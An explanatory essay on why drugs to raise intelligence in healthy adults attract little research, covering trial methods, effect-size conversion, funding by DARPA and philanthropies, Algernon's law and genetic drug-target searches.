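# Why drugs to improve thinking in healthy adults attract little serious research

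## What enhancement by drugs means and how a gain is measured

Pharmacological cognitive enhancement is the use of a drug, hormone or other molecule to improve thinking in someone who has no illness that impairs it. Thinking here includes attention, memory, mental speed, planning and reasoning. The best-known substances are caffeine, methylphenidate (Ritalin), amphetamine salts (Adderall) and modafinil. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate and amphetamine salts for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder of uncontrollable sleepiness. *The Psychonauts' World of Cognitive Enhancers* recounts that Corneliu Giurgea coined the word "nootropic", from the Greek for "mind" and "turning", after piracetam appeared to help memory in clinical trials. The word now covers any substance that people take or sell to improve thinking, whether or not it works.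 In *Benefits and Harms of 'Smart Drugs' (Nootropics) in Healthy Individuals*, Schifano, Catalani and colleagues cite a classification of 1,705 such molecules, about 42% of which were either candidate dementia drugs or molecules that developers had dropped in mid- or late-stage trials.

Use is common, though how common depends on what is counted. *Leistungssteigernde Mittel im Alltag und im Arbeitsleben* (Milin, Ebel and Schäfer, 2026) reports a representative German survey of 22,101 adults, in which 69.9% had taken something to think better over a year. Caffeinated drinks were used by 62.4%, supplements or home remedies by 31.4%, and prescription drugs by 3.7%. *Differing Behaviors Around Adult Nonmedical Use of Prescription Stimulants and Opioids* reports that 1.9% of adults in the United States used prescription stimulants nonmedically in a year, though some of them will have wanted a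 high or a smaller appetite. *Beyond attention* gives a much higher figure for drugs such as methylphenidate, 14% of the general population, up from 5% in 2015. The 14% figure comes from a survey that recruited self-selected respondents through media outlets, so it is probably too high.

Estimates of the market vary just as much. NutraIngredients' *The evolution of cognitive health supplements market* (2025) puts American sales of cognitive-health supplements at about $359 million a year. Euromonitor's *The diffusion principle* puts 2025 retail sales of products with memory-related claims at about $2.66 billion.

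The research looks small by comparison. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (Ilieva, Hook and Farah, 2015) pooled 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate in rested, healthy adults. The studies had 1,409 participants in total, or about 29 each, and every study gave a single dose. Ilieva and her colleagues found one study of repeated doses but left it out because no other study was comparable. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) added modafinil, but there was still only enough data to analyse short-term effects.

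Nobody has documented a large programme, by a company or a government, to raise the intelligence of healthy adults with drugs. One explanation is that nobody with serious money or talent has tried. Another is that there is little to find, because evolution would already have made any simple change that improved the brain without a drawback (an argument known as Algernon's law). A third is that sick people have the stronger claim on research money, and healthy people have less reason to accept a drug's risks. A separate argument for urgency is that only substantially smarter people are likely to solve AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their makers and users intend) before those systems become dangerous.

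### Where enhancement begins

Philosophers and psychologists have defined enhancement in several ways, and *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* sets out the main ones. The broadest definition includes any improvement on a person's previous level that raises their chances of a good life, so a patient whose medicine works has been enhanced. A narrower definition requires a rise beyond some normal level. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg instead consider a person enhanced if an intervention improves some part of their thinking without correcting a specific, identifiable pathology.

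Suppose a pill raises the memory of a woman with no diagnosis from worse than that of 80% of people to just below average. Bostrom and Sandberg would call this enhancement, though someone who requires a rise above the normal level would not. Their definition is more useful for reading trials, because trials recruit by diagnosis. A healthy adult, in this sense, is one without a diagnosed condition affecting cognition, and many such adults think slowly or forget a lot.

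The same tablet can therefore be treatment for one person and enhancement for another. A doctor may prescribe methylphenidate to a patient with ADHD, who may sell it to a student. Doctors can also prescribe off-label, meaning for a purpose the regulator has not approved. A drug that helps the patient may not help the student. *How Realistic Are the Scientific Assumptions of the Neuroenhancement Debate?* gives the example of insulin, which people with diabetes need but which can harm people without diabetes.

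Restoring a tired person to normal is different from enhancing a rested one. A nurse who takes modafinil at four in the morning may think much better than she would have without it, but still worse than after a night's sleep. Milin and colleagues distinguish raising performance above a person's usual level from maintaining it under strain, and their review suggests that much use at work is of the second kind. To isolate enhancement, reviewers have to exclude sleep-deprived volunteers, as Ilieva and Roberts both did. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) likewise drew on 19 placebo-controlled trials in adults who were not sleep-deprived.

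Caffeine makes a gain harder to measure. If experimenters tell regular coffee drinkers to abstain on the day of the test, a stimulant may only relieve their withdrawal. For this reason, Ilieva and colleagues recorded which studies had imposed such a ban.

Slowing the decline that comes with age also differs from enhancement. A drug that did this might leave a 65-year-old's scores unchanged, and the benefit would show only after years, when she scored higher than similar people who hadn't taken it. NutraIngredients names an ageing population intent on staying sharp as a major contributor to the supplement market, so sellers have little reason to distinguish the two. The volunteers in the trials that Roberts and colleagues pooled were mostly in their twenties, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about whether a supplement protects a retired person's memory.

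### How the substances act

Most drugs that people take to think better alter chemical signalling between nerve cells for a few hours. Nerve cells communicate by releasing neurotransmitters, such as dopamine, which they then reabsorb. Methylphenidate blocks the reabsorption of dopamine and norepinephrine, so more of both stays between cells. Amphetamine makes cells release more of both. Caffeine blocks the receptors for adenosine, a substance that promotes sleepiness. Donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug, slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, a neurotransmitter important for memory.

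These effects occur only while the drug is in the body. The stimulant studies in Ilieva's review tested people between half an hour and four and a half hours after the dose. *Pills or Push-Ups?* (Caviola and Faber, 2015) describes an inverted U, in which performance rises with the dose up to a point and then falls.

Hormones act more widely because glands release them into the blood, which carries them to most of the body. Many hormones change which genes a cell uses, and the full effect can take days or weeks to appear. Thyroid hormone, cortisol, testosterone and oestrogen all reach the brain, but they also reach the heart, bones and reproductive organs, so a hormone taken to improve thinking acts on the rest of the body too.

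Developmental signalling molecules direct the growth, wiring or maturation of the brain. The standard example is growth factors, proteins that help nerve cells survive, extend branches and form connections. These signalling molecules are of interest because of plasticity, the capacity of connections between nerve cells to change with experience. In certain circuits, plasticity is unusually high during spans of early life called critical periods. A molecule that reopened a critical period in an adult might produce a gain that lasted after the drug wore off, but it might also cause lasting damage.

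These groups overlap. Thyroid hormone, for example, guides brain development before birth and regulates metabolism for the rest of life.

### How a trial isolates the effect of a drug

People who take a stimulant often feel sharper, but that feeling is poor evidence that they think better. In a placebo-controlled trial, researchers randomly give some participants the drug and others an identical-looking dummy. In a double-blind trial, neither the participants nor the staff who test them know who received the drug until the end. If the drug group scores higher by more than chance would explain, the drug is the likely cause. Blinding is imperfect with stimulants because a racing heart strongly suggests that a participant received the drug.

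*Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) describes the two usual trial designs. In a parallel-group trial, each person receives either the drug or the placebo, and the researchers compare the groups. In a crossover trial, each person takes both at different times, in random order, and the researchers compare each person's results on the drug with their own results on the placebo.

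The crossover design gives a more precise estimate from the same number of people because it removes the large, stable differences between them. Suppose 30 people take part and their scores have a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 1. In a parallel trial with 15 people in each group, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of the error due to chance) is √(2/15), or about 0.37. In a crossover trial it is √(2(1 − r)/30), where r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two occasions. If r is 0.7, the value that Roberts and his co-authors assumed when a study did not report one, the standard error falls to about 0.14.

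Giving each person both the drug and the placebo has two drawbacks. People improve at a memory test by taking it twice, and randomizing the order spreads this practice effect evenly over drug and placebo but does not remove it. The first treatment must also wear off before the second begins. A dose of methylphenidate wears off in a day or two, but the effects of a drug that rewired the brain might never do so, and researchers would have to test it in separate groups. The design behind much of the existing evidence is therefore unsuited to the drugs most likely to have a lasting effect.

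### From a standardised difference to IQ points

One study counts the words that people recall from a list and another times their reactions in milliseconds. To compare the two, researchers divide each result by the spread of scores. This gives the standardised mean difference (SMD):

SMD = (average score on the drug − average score on placebo) / standard deviation of scores

If people on placebo recall 10 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and people on the drug recall 10.6, the standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0.6/3, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large. Hedges' g, which Ilieva and her co-authors report, is the SMD corrected for small samples.

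Intelligence tests use a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so multiplying a standardized mean difference by 15 converts it to points on that kind of scale.

| SMD | Conventional size | Points on a scale like IQ | Where a person of average ability would then stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 3 | above 58% of people on placebo |
| 0.5 | moderate | 7.5 | above 69% |
| 0.8 | large | 12 | above 79% |

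The conversion works only if the SD in the formula describes differences between people, as Hopkins and Rowlands say it should. In a crossover trial, the gain could instead be scaled by the SD of each person's change from placebo to drug. If people keep nearly the same ranking on both days (a correlation of 0.9), the changes in the word-list example have an SD of only 1.3 words, and the same gain of 0.6 words comes out at 0.45, more than double the original figure. Ilieva and her co-authors give more weight to scaling by differences between people, because it shows how far the drug moves someone along the normal range.

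An SMD also depends on the choice of volunteers, because it divides the drug's effect by the SD within a particular study. A university's students vary less than the public does. If their SD is two thirds of the public's, an SMD of 0.2 in students equals 2 points on the general scale.

Most of the averages people quote come from meta-analyses, which combine the standardized mean differences from many trials and give more weight to the more precise ones. Publication bias inflates these averages, because meta-analyses depend on published trials and positive results are published more often than null ones.

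### A better test score and a better mind

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and general intelligence, or g, is the common factor behind that tendency. A score on any single test reflects g in part. The rest comes from abilities particular to that test, effort on the day and luck, so a gain of 3 points on one memory test is not the same as a gain of 3 points in intelligence.

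A gain on one test can be much smaller when measured across a whole battery. In a simplified case, a battery has ten tests, each correlated at 0.5 with every other. If a drug raises the score on one test by 0.2 SD and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average score rises by 0.02. The average has an SD of about 0.74, because high and low scores on different tests partly cancel, so the overall gain is 0.02/0.74, or 0.027 SD. On an IQ scale, where one SD is 15 points, a gain of 3 points on one test becomes 0.4 points on the whole battery. Even that overstates the gain in general ability (g), because nothing common to the ten tests has changed.

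A drug that raised g itself by 3 points would instead raise scores on all ten tests in the same battery by roughly 2 points, because each test has a correlation of about 0.7 with g. To show a gain in general intelligence, researchers would have to look for that broad, even rise, which they could not detect with a single test.

The results for stimulants look less consistent. In Roberts's averages for rested adults, methylphenidate improved recall but had no detectable effect on switching between tasks. Research on mental training gives another reason for caution, since practice on computerised tasks can raise scores on memory and reasoning tests. Caviola and Faber note that other researchers doubt whether such gains carry over to everyday life.

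Few trials have measured intelligence, and Ilieva's meta-analysis left out those that did because it covered only memory and self-control. Ilieva, Boland and Farah had measured intelligence in an earlier amphetamine trial. *Neurocognitive, Autonomic, and Mood Effects of Adderall* reports that they found no significant effect, although the participants believed their thinking had improved.

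## The view that nobody has seriously tried

Stimulants have produced only modest results in rested adults, but nobody designed them to make healthy people more intelligent. Companies developed most of the enhancers now in use, including modafinil and donepezil, for patients, and researchers later tested them in healthy volunteers. On this view, the weak results provide very little evidence about what a research programme aimed at enhancement would find.

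The way companies select compounds makes the argument stronger. A company looking for a dementia drug keeps only the molecules that help patients whose nerve cells are dying. It would drop a molecule that did nothing for those patients but helped a healthy 30-year-old reason a little better, and nobody would learn of that benefit. Many compounds could be lost this way. In *Cause profile*, an Effective Altruism Forum post assessing whether the field deserves charitable money, Altman (2022) cites a 2011 review that listed more than 50 drugs in development for thinking problems in psychiatric and neurological illness.

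But drugs for patients act on dopamine, acetylcholine and other systems that a programme for healthy people would probably have tried first. The first human trials of new drugs also usually enrol healthy volunteers, and some include mental tests, so a company could have found a large gain by accident. These trials are small and could easily have missed a gain of 3 IQ points, but a gain of 15 would have been much harder to miss.

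### The exchange between Dw629 and Benson-Tilsen

On LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, a user called Dw629 wrote that no drug company had wanted or tried to raise general intelligence, and that nobody had worked on the problem with the resources of a large company or a government. One of Dw629's examples was a strain of mice engineered to make extra NR2B, a component of a receptor involved in learning. These mice have existed since 1999, and on one learning test they did twice as well as ordinary mice. Dw629 knew of no drug that safely and selectively strengthens NR2B in people.

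Dw629 suggested two ways to look for such drugs. Researchers could compare the brains of people with high and average IQs, or work out how the regions most involved in reasoning function, and then look for molecules that reproduce or strengthen the relevant features. Dw629 also named several newer compounds and passed on users' reports that one of them had raised their IQs by up to 7 points. These reports are weak evidence because, according to Dw629, people took the professionally administered tests only once, to limit practice effects, which left no earlier score for comparison.

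Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (making people substantially more intelligent by biological or technical means), replied that he could not evaluate the evidence but found it intriguing. He asked whether anyone competent had drawn up a plan for dealing with regulators and taken it to venture capitalists or philanthropists. Dw629 repeated that nobody seemed to have invested seriously. Benson-Tilsen concluded that if Dw629's claims were true, everyone was "dropping the ball for no good reason".

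That conclusion is conditional, and neither of them reported a systematic search for past programmes. The conclusion also goes further than the claim that nobody has tried. Dw629 had already argued that the research is neglected because raising a healthy person's IQ does not count as treating a disease. If that keeps a company from selling the drug, investors have a good reason to stay away, even if society would gain from the research.

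### Calls for research

In *Nature* in 2008, Henry Greely and colleagues called for a programme of research into how healthy people use drugs to improve their thinking and how those drugs affect them. In 2015 Barbara Sahakian and Sharon Morein-Zamir of the University of Cambridge asked funders and policy-makers to make such research a priority. Applied Clinical Trials' *The Lancet Psychiatry* (2015) quotes Morein-Zamir saying that scientists knew "next to nothing" about long-term effects in healthy people.

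Both appeals were mainly about drugs that people already took. Sahakian and Morein-Zamir wanted evidence on benefits and dangers so that regulators could write clear guidelines, although they also saw merit in developing safer and more effective enhancers. A funder could have met most of their request with long trials of Ritalin and modafinil, without looking for a new drug.

In their military review, *Cognition enhancement by modafinil*, Kelley, Webb and colleagues (2012) looked for trials that could guide the armed forces' use of drugs such as dextroamphetamine, modafinil and caffeine. Only three studies met their criteria, partly because they included only studies relevant to military research. All three tested modafinil, and the pooled effect in rested adults was fairly weak and limited to some aspects of thinking. Kelley and colleagues called the gap in the literature their main finding.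 Three years later, Ilieva and her colleagues found far more studies of stimulants, but these tested single doses and so could not show long-term effects.

### Who has paid for research

Altman estimates that funding for enhancement by drugs and supplements was between $5 million and $25 million a year over the decade before 2022. The range is wide because governments may have spent money in secret and because some research on disease also contributes. Alzheimer's research received $2.24 billion and ADHD research $70 million, and he guesses that less than 1% of this was relevant to enhancement. One per cent would be about $23 million, so disease research could account for almost all of the funding at the top of his range. He estimates spending on ageing research at $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion, which is 72 to 900 times as much as enhancement received.

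He also searched the grants database of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, for "cognitive enhancement", "modafinil" and "nootropic". He found no funded project in healthy people. This search would miss a study that its authors described as research on memory or attention, so some relevant work may exist, although a large programme would be harder to overlook.

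Most of the other known funding comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and from charitable funds. The amounts in the table come from Altman, except the last, which the funder announced.

| Funder | Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA, Continuous Assisted Performance | from 2001 | Prevent the mental decline that sleep loss causes | no clear figure |
| DARPA, Preventing Sleep Deprivation | by 2006 | Sustain performance without adequate sleep | $100 million in grants |
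| European Economic Area and Norway Grants | 2009–2014 funding period | Study whether enhancement is ethically acceptable | $1.1 million |
| Effective Altruism Funds | by 2022 | Trials of creatine, a dietary supplement, and Altman's own profile | no figure given |
| DARPA, AWARE | 2024 | Restore alertness after sleep loss with a drug and light | no clear figure |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | Human self-enhancement by any method | $2–4 million planned |

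The military programmes had a narrower aim than raising intelligence. DARPA's *Continuous Assisted Performance (CAP)* (2001) invited proposals for preventing the decline in thinking that follows sleep loss. John Carney, who ran the programme, told Coghill of the trade publication BioWorld that he ultimately wanted a pill to counteract what lack of sleep does to the brain. He said existing stimulants raised alertness briefly without changing the brain's basic ability to process information. DARPA's *Preventing Sleep Deprivation* gives the examples of a pilot who must fly for 30 hours or more and special forces on a rescue mission of 48 to 72 hours.

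The $100 million went toward restoring tired people to normal, so it does not contradict the claim that nobody has tried to enhance rested people. But it shows that a government will pay for drugs that act on healthy brains when it has a practical use for them.

DARPA's *Improving Warfighter Alertness Safely Without Off-Target Effects* (2024), which announced the AWARE programme, still lists caffeine and prescription stimulants such as dextroamphetamine as the state of the art after sleep loss. The agency had not replaced stimulants more than two decades after Carney set out to do so. This counts somewhat against the idea that a directed programme would quickly find something better, although keeping soldiers alert is a different problem from making rested people more intelligent.

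Some of DARPA's other work on sleep is further from a usable drug. *Somnus* calls for animal studies of molecules, and of interactions with gut microbes, that might explain how sleep restores thinking. *Engineering Sleep for Cognitive Performance* calls for a wearable device that makes sleep more restorative without drugs.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, opened a round on human self-enhancement in 2026, partly in the hope that more intelligent people could keep pace with AI. The round was open to technical research on any method and to philosophical work on how people should use the results, so drugs may get none of the money. Applications closed on 8 July, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations by the end of November. As of mid-November, it had listed $63.64 million in awards from its main round but none from the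 self-enhancement round. The self-enhancement round was expected to award $2–4 million, but it may award more, since the main round came to more than twice the top of its planned range.

Benson-Tilsen is one of the round's recommenders, who assess applications and jointly advise on grants. Writing as TsviBT (2026) in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, he favours reprogenetics, technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*, an appeal for his own organisation, also calls this the most feasible way to amplify intelligence.

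He has little interest in projects whose best plausible result is a small gain, though he might support one with a reasonable chance of a small but real improvement, by which he means a greater ability to solve hard problems. Staying awake longer, feeling better or scoring higher on tests that do not generalise would not qualify, which rules out most of what DARPA has paid for. He would welcome something faster than reprogenetics but sees no method that seems likely to work. So even a funder's adviser who wants far more intelligent people and took Dw629's claims seriously is not looking mainly to drugs.

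Other philanthropic interest has mostly consisted of suggestions. *Cognitive enhancement research and development (nootropics, devices, …)* is a proposal to the philanthropic Future Fund for more rigorous research at every stage from the laboratory to the finished product. *Improving individual reasoning or cognition*, a page from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, mentions research on safe nootropics such as creatine as one possible strategy and cites Altman's profile in support.

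### What a successful drug would be worth

Altman compares a hypothetical drug with cash transfers to poor households, a common benchmark for charities. He assumes that the drug raises IQ by 15 points and that each point adds 1% to wages. He also allows a 20% chance that it has no such effect, which makes the expected rise in income 12%. He puts the cost at about $106 per person by spreading $1 billion of development over a billion users and adding a year of daily pills at the price Britain's health service pays for modafinil. On these figures the drug would be 0.97 times as cost-effective as cash, or 10.3 times if it cost only $10 per person.

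The calculation has two flaws, which partly offset each other. He counts 35 years of higher pay but the cost of only one year of pills, which would make sense only if the effect lasted after people stopped taking them. If they had to keep taking the drug, it would cost about 19 times as much, even after discounting future years at his rate of 4%. He also counts the benefit for only 13% of people (the 44% of the world's population in the labour force, multiplied by the 30% he expects to benefit) but the cost for everyone. Counting the cost only for those who benefit would improve the result by a factor of 7.6. With both changes, the drug is about 0.4 times as cost-effective as cash.

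The assumed gain of 15 points matters more than either flaw. Altman's table converts the average effect of modafinil to 1.5 points, a tenth as much. The highest figure is 10.8 points for creatine, and he warns that this result may apply only to young vegetarians and vegans. He thinks research has a good chance of finding something that adds about 15 points, but the cost-effectiveness estimate assumes such a drug, so it isn't evidence that one exists.

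He names two barriers to progress. The first is poor coordination. Most advances have been by-products of other fields, and he found only one specialist journal and no reputable conference. The second is that regulators license medicines to treat specific conditions, so a company has no clear route to approval for a drug that makes healthy people think better.

Altman also recalls a 2005 prediction that the size of the market would lead industry to expand its efforts rapidly over the next 20 years. This does not seem to have happened, and he suggests that hidden costs or barriers may explain why. The lack of expansion is consistent with the view that nobody has tried, but equally consistent with companies having considered the idea and decided against it.

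### What would refute the view

Evidence of a large programme would disprove the claim that nobody has run one. That evidence might be in a company's archive or a classified military file, and Altman cautions that the results of government research may not be public. Evidence of a failed programme would weaken the view further, because it would also suggest that there was little to find.

The claim that a directed search would find much better drugs is harder to test. Companies could start cheaply by publishing the mental-test results from their first trials of new drugs in healthy volunteers. If hundreds of compounds had been tested this way and none had produced a broad gain, the industry would already have carried out a rough search unintentionally. A more expensive test would be to run the directed search itself, giving drugs with several unrelated mechanisms to large groups of rested,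 healthy adults for months and measuring general intelligence with a full battery of tests. If none of the drugs raised it by more than a point or two, lack of effort would no longer be a good explanation for the weak results.

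## The view that there is little to find

One explanation for the weak results so far is too little effort. Another is that natural selection, which has been acting on the human brain for hundreds of thousands of years, may have left few large improvements for a drug company to find.

### Algernon's law

The argument takes its name from a mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, which becomes brilliant after brain surgery and then declines. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, put it this way: "Any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage." The reasoning runs as follows:

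1. Intelligence helped our ancestors to survive and raise children, so natural selection favoured mutations that increased it.
2. A single mutation can make a simple change to the brain, such as a little more of one neurotransmitter. Over thousands of generations, most such mutations must have arisen many times.
3. If one of them had brought a large gain in intelligence at no cost, its carriers would have left more descendants, and by now everyone would have it.
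4. Since we don't have it, any simple change that would make us much more intelligent must have had a cost that outweighed the benefit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about advanced AI, also tried to answer one objection to this view. Evolution can get stuck when the parts of an organ depend on each other so heavily that any change breaks something, so it might have missed ways to improve the brain. He argued that the brain's higher abilities are too recent for many such dependencies to have formed.

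The law applies to a drug when a mutation could have had the same effect. Donepezil slows the breakdown of acetylcholine, but the body could do the same by making slightly less of the enzyme that breaks it down. If extra acetylcholine made healthy people much more intelligent without drawbacks, they would probably have it already.

The law is much stronger against large gains than against small ones. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, give the example of a mutation that raises reproductive success by 0.1%. If it starts in 0.01% of the population, it takes about 9,200 generations to reach half (its odds grow by a factor of 1.001 each generation, and ln(10,000)/0.001 is about 9,200). At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, a large part of the history of our species. A mutation with ten times the advantage would need only 23,000 years.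 Many small improvements could therefore have had too little time to spread, and a pill that added 2 IQ points would be much less surprising than one that added 15.

The disadvantage described by the law is also a disadvantage for reproduction, which a person taking a drug may not mind. Yudkowsky compared his law to Murphy's law, something an engineer needs to know rather than a law of physics, and wrote that it "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident". By a 2002 mailing-list message, *Re: improvement via evolution*, he had softened the wording, calling a simple enhancement only "probably" a net disadvantage.

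### Three ways around the law

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) turned the law into a question to ask about any proposed enhancement: if it would be an improvement, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" If nobody can answer, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback or doesn't work. They accept three kinds of answer: the trade-offs have changed since our ancestors' time, we value something other than reproductive fitness, or evolution could not have produced the design.

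Food supply is the clearest example of a changed trade-off. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. Hunter-gatherers were often short of food, so a brain that used more energy could have killed them even if it worked better. Today the extra food needed would be trivial. For someone who eats 2,000 calories a day, a 10% rise in the brain's energy use comes to 40 calories, or about half a slice of bread. Bostrom and Sandberg cite studies in which higher blood glucose improved performance on demanding tasks, and they suggest looking for ways to increase mental energy. A drug might do this, although it's unclear from their argument whether a well-fed adult's brain is short enough of energy to benefit. Their other suggestions, more brain growth in the womb or a longer period of growth in infancy, couldn't help people who are already adults.

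The demands on attention have changed too. Our ancestors needed to notice a predator at the edge of their vision, while an office worker needs to concentrate on a spreadsheet. Bostrom and colleagues cite methylphenidate and amphetamine as shifting the balance towards sustained focus and away from more relaxed thinking and awareness of one's surroundings. Such a drug can be useful without making anyone more intelligent in general.

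They are more cautious about caffeine and modafinil. Sleep does more than save energy, and scientists understand its other functions poorly, so a drug that lets people sleep less may do harm that plentiful food does not offset.

Contraceptives are the standard example of a goal that differs from evolution's. Humans didn't evolve an off-switch for fertility because it would have reduced reproduction. The closest parallel in thinking is motivation. Yudkowsky pointed out that people get bored and burn out when they work on one problem for months, and suggested that evolution limited their mental energy because such effort did little for reproduction. A mathematician might want a drug that kept her interested in the same proof for a year, even if it led her to have fewer children.

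Intelligence itself fits this exception less well, because it probably helped our ancestors and we value it too. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that when we value a trait that evolution also favored, an apparently easy way to enhance it probably has a large hidden drawback. They note that people with higher IQs have fewer children in many modern societies, but that pattern is too recent to explain how the brain evolved.

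Evolution may also have been unable to reach a good design, or may not have had time. It sometimes gets stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes things worse although several changes together would make them better. A pharmacologist could in principle make several changes at once by combining drugs that are useless or harmful separately. Lactose digestion is an example of evolution not having had enough time. Only about 35% of the world's adults can digest lactose, because selection for the ability began just 5,000 to 10,000 years ago. A lactase pill lets the rest digest it. If geneticists found a recent variant that improved thinking and was still spreading, a drug that copied its effect would pass the test for the same reason.

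Bostrom and colleagues count a drug as an exception to Algernon's law only if evolution could not have produced the same effect by any other means. It isn't enough that the human body has never made the molecule. Caffeine, for example, blocks adenosine receptors, but a mutation could have made those receptors less sensitive. Most nootropics likewise adjust signals that the brain already controls. Antibiotics, which critics of the law often cite as simple molecules that succeeded where evolution had failed, work differently. Penicillin attacks the cell walls of bacteria, and no small adjustment to a human receptor could do that.

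### Branwen's application to nootropics

Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about nootropics, has used these exceptions to explain what he takes. He takes vitamin D because he gets much less sun than his ancestors did, and melatonin because they had no electric light in the evening. He thinks modafinil may be an exception because it raises energy use, since its side effects include weight loss, and he justifies nicotine in a similar way. Weight loss is weak evidence of higher energy use, because people also lose weight when a drug reduces their appetite. He was unsure about piracetam but allowed that its effect might be too small for the law to rule out.

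Branwen also cites nutrition as evidence that little remains to be found. By his estimate, correcting iodine and iron deficiencies has raised average IQ by about 10 points, but each deficiency can be corrected only once, and decades of large dietary surveys have found nothing else comparable. But these surveys cover only what people already eat, so they are a poor guide to new drugs.

One critic pointed out that 100 nootropics can form about 10³⁰ combinations, so researchers who test them one at a time cover almost none of the possibilities. Branwen replied that a combination nobody can find is of no practical use. His reply holds if researchers search blindly, but researchers who understood a pathway well enough to predict which drugs would work together might need to test only a few combinations.

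### Trade-offs between mental abilities

Algernon's question applies to the mice Dw629 cited, which had extra NR2B, a part of the NMDA receptor. The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig asked why no known natural population has extra NMDA receptors if they improve memory so easily. They answered that a gain in one respect usually brings a loss in another, either within the same task or in a different ability.

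Attention shows how this can happen within a task. Someone searching for a solution has to decide how long to pursue one idea before switching to the next. In Hills and Hertwig's illustration, the payoff from an idea after t seconds is 1 − e^(−0.6t), so it rises quickly and then levels off, and each switch takes 5 seconds. The average payoff per second is therefore:

(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

Performance peaks when a person switches to a new idea after about 3 seconds. It is more than a third lower at 10 seconds, because the person keeps working on an idea that is no longer productive. A drug that lengthens attention would therefore help someone who switches after 1 second but harm someone who already switches after about 3. Hills and Hertwig cite studies in which modafinil and amphetamine helped weaker performers, while stronger ones gained nothing or did worse.

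Losses in other abilities follow from diminishing returns. Suppose two abilities draw on the same limited resource, and evolution has divided it so that a little more would benefit either one equally. As a drug shifts more of the resource to memory, each gain in memory is smaller than the last, while each loss in the other ability is larger. Hills and Hertwig give the example of Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian with an apparently limitless memory who complained that he couldn't remember faces, because he saw every change of expression as something new.

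One famous case is weak evidence that mental abilities trade off against each other, and the general pattern among people suggests that they mostly don't. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence. If abilities mostly competed for resources, those people would tend to do badly on the other tests. Trade-offs could still exist within each brain, hidden by larger differences between people in health or genes. But the positive correlations show that a brain can be better than average at many things at once.

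### Thousands of variants of tiny effect

Some healthy people have IQs above 130, so human biology allows much better thinking than average. A drug developer would like to know what is different about their brains and copy it, but genetics suggests that there are a very large number of differences, each very small.

In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers compare people's DNA at a huge number of positions to find variants associated with higher scores. *Genetic contributions to variation in general cognitive function* (2015) pooled 53,949 middle-aged and older adults and found associations in only three regions of the genome, although common variants together accounted for 28–29% of the differences between people. *Study of 300,486 individuals identifies 148 independent genetic loci* (2018) had more than five times as many participants and found 148 regions. Genetic scores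 that combined many variants still predicted at most 4.3% of the differences in new samples. *Longitudinal genetic studies of cognitive characteristics* puts the figure at about 1%.

By a rough calculation, each variant has very little effect. If the 148 regions contributed equally to the 4.3%, each would account for 0.029% of the variance. For a variant at a frequency of 50%, the share of variance it explains is half the square of its effect per copy, so each copy would raise the score by about 0.024 standard deviations, or 0.36 IQ points. A drug that only reproduced one such variant would be useless, and no single receptor stands out as a target.

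But a drug can change its target far more than a common variant does. Statins lower LDL cholesterol by blocking the enzyme HMG-CoA reductase. Common variants near the gene for that enzyme change LDL by only about 2% per copy, whereas a statin typically lowers it by 30–50%. The variants have small effects because they barely alter the enzyme's activity, even though the enzyme strongly affects LDL. If a drug to improve thinking also had about 20 times the effect of its corresponding variant, the 0.36 points would become about 7.

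The 7-point figure is not a reliable forecast. Lower LDL is better for the heart over a wide range, but many brain signals work best at a middle level, so pushing one 20 times further could easily make thinking worse. Timing is another difficulty. *Genetic Overlap between General Cognitive Function and Schizophrenia* reports that many of the relevant genes help to produce nerve cells and guide their development, so a drug that acted on those genes in a 30-year-old might come decades too late. Other genes on the list regulate synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Synapses keep changing throughout life, so these genes are more plausible targets in adults.

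The same review describes some evidence against a hidden drawback to higher intelligence. Smeland and colleagues identified 21 regions of the genome that influence both cognition and schizophrenia. At 18 of them, a higher risk of schizophrenia went with worse cognitive performance. If evolution had held intelligence down to protect people from this illness, the opposite pattern should have been more common. The drawback might still lie elsewhere, for example in energy use or fertility.

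### Searching genetic data for drug targets

Researchers have begun to use these data to look for drugs. *Identifying nootropic drug targets via large-scale cognitive GWAS and transcriptomics* (Lam, Chen and colleagues, 2021) combined genetic associations with data on which genes are active in which tissues. The activity data are useful because a drug developer needs to know which gene a variant affects and whether to raise or lower that gene's activity. Most of the associated variants lie outside the protein-coding parts of genes, so their position alone often doesn't show which gene they affect.

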